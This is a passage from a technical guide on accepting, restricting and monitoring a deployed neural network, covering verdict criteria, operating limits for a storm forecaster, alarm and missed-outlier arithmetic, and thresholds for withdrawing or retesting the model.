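4. If anyone could gain from making the network fail, ask people who didn't build the defence to design an adaptive attack.
5. Calculate false alarms and missed outliers at the frequencies expected in use, including the worst day.
6. Choose a verdict from the table.

| Finding | Verdict |
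|---|---|
| Every requirement met, with enough tests | Accept |
| A family fails or lacks tests, but a rule outside the network can keep those inputs away or send them to a working fallback | Restrict to the inputs that passed |
| A family fails and nobody can exclude or recognise it in time | Reject |
| Ordinary accuracy or the number of alarms is unacceptable | Reject, or change the threshold and test again on new data |

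#### Setting operating limits

Suppose the storm forecaster passes its tests for storms that stay above 920 hectopascals and fails for stronger ones. It should then be replaced by a physical model whenever the measured pressure is below 920 or a physical model forecasts that the pressure could fall below 920. The second condition is needed because networks in the cyclone experiments failed on storms that began at moderate strength and then intensified.

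Limits on single quantities also let through inputs whose measurements are each normal but rarely occur together. The developer can add a limit on an input's distance from the nearest training examples, then test how many marginal inputs it catches and how many ordinary ones it blocks.

An operating limit can also fail. Waymo's restrictions after its flood recall still let cars reach flooded streets, so a system also needs a safe response to inputs the limit was meant to exclude.

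#### Monitoring the network in use

The number of alarms is a poor guide to the number of outliers when outliers are rare. In the example with a million inputs, doubling the outliers raises the number of alarms from 50,850 to 51,700. If the false-alarm rate instead rises from 5% to 5.1%, the number of alarms increases slightly more, to 51,849. Staff therefore need to record which alarms were real.

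Missed outliers raise no alarm. A random check of 10,000 accepted inputs would find about one of the 100 that the detector missed. Checking the accepted inputs closest to the threshold should find more, but it won't find outliers on which the network was highly confident. To find those, the developer has to trace complaints, accidents and returned goods back to the inputs that caused them.

The developer should also decide in advance when to withdraw the network. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means about 100 failures in a million inputs. At that rate, chance alone would produce 120 or more only about 3% of the time, so 120 confirmed failures would be a reasonable threshold for withdrawal. If a failure could kill someone, the developer should withdraw the network after the first one.

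New weights, a new training recipe, a different camera or a wider operating area can each invalidate the earlier tests. The developer should then repeat the procedure with fresh test data and keep the previous network available until the new one passes.
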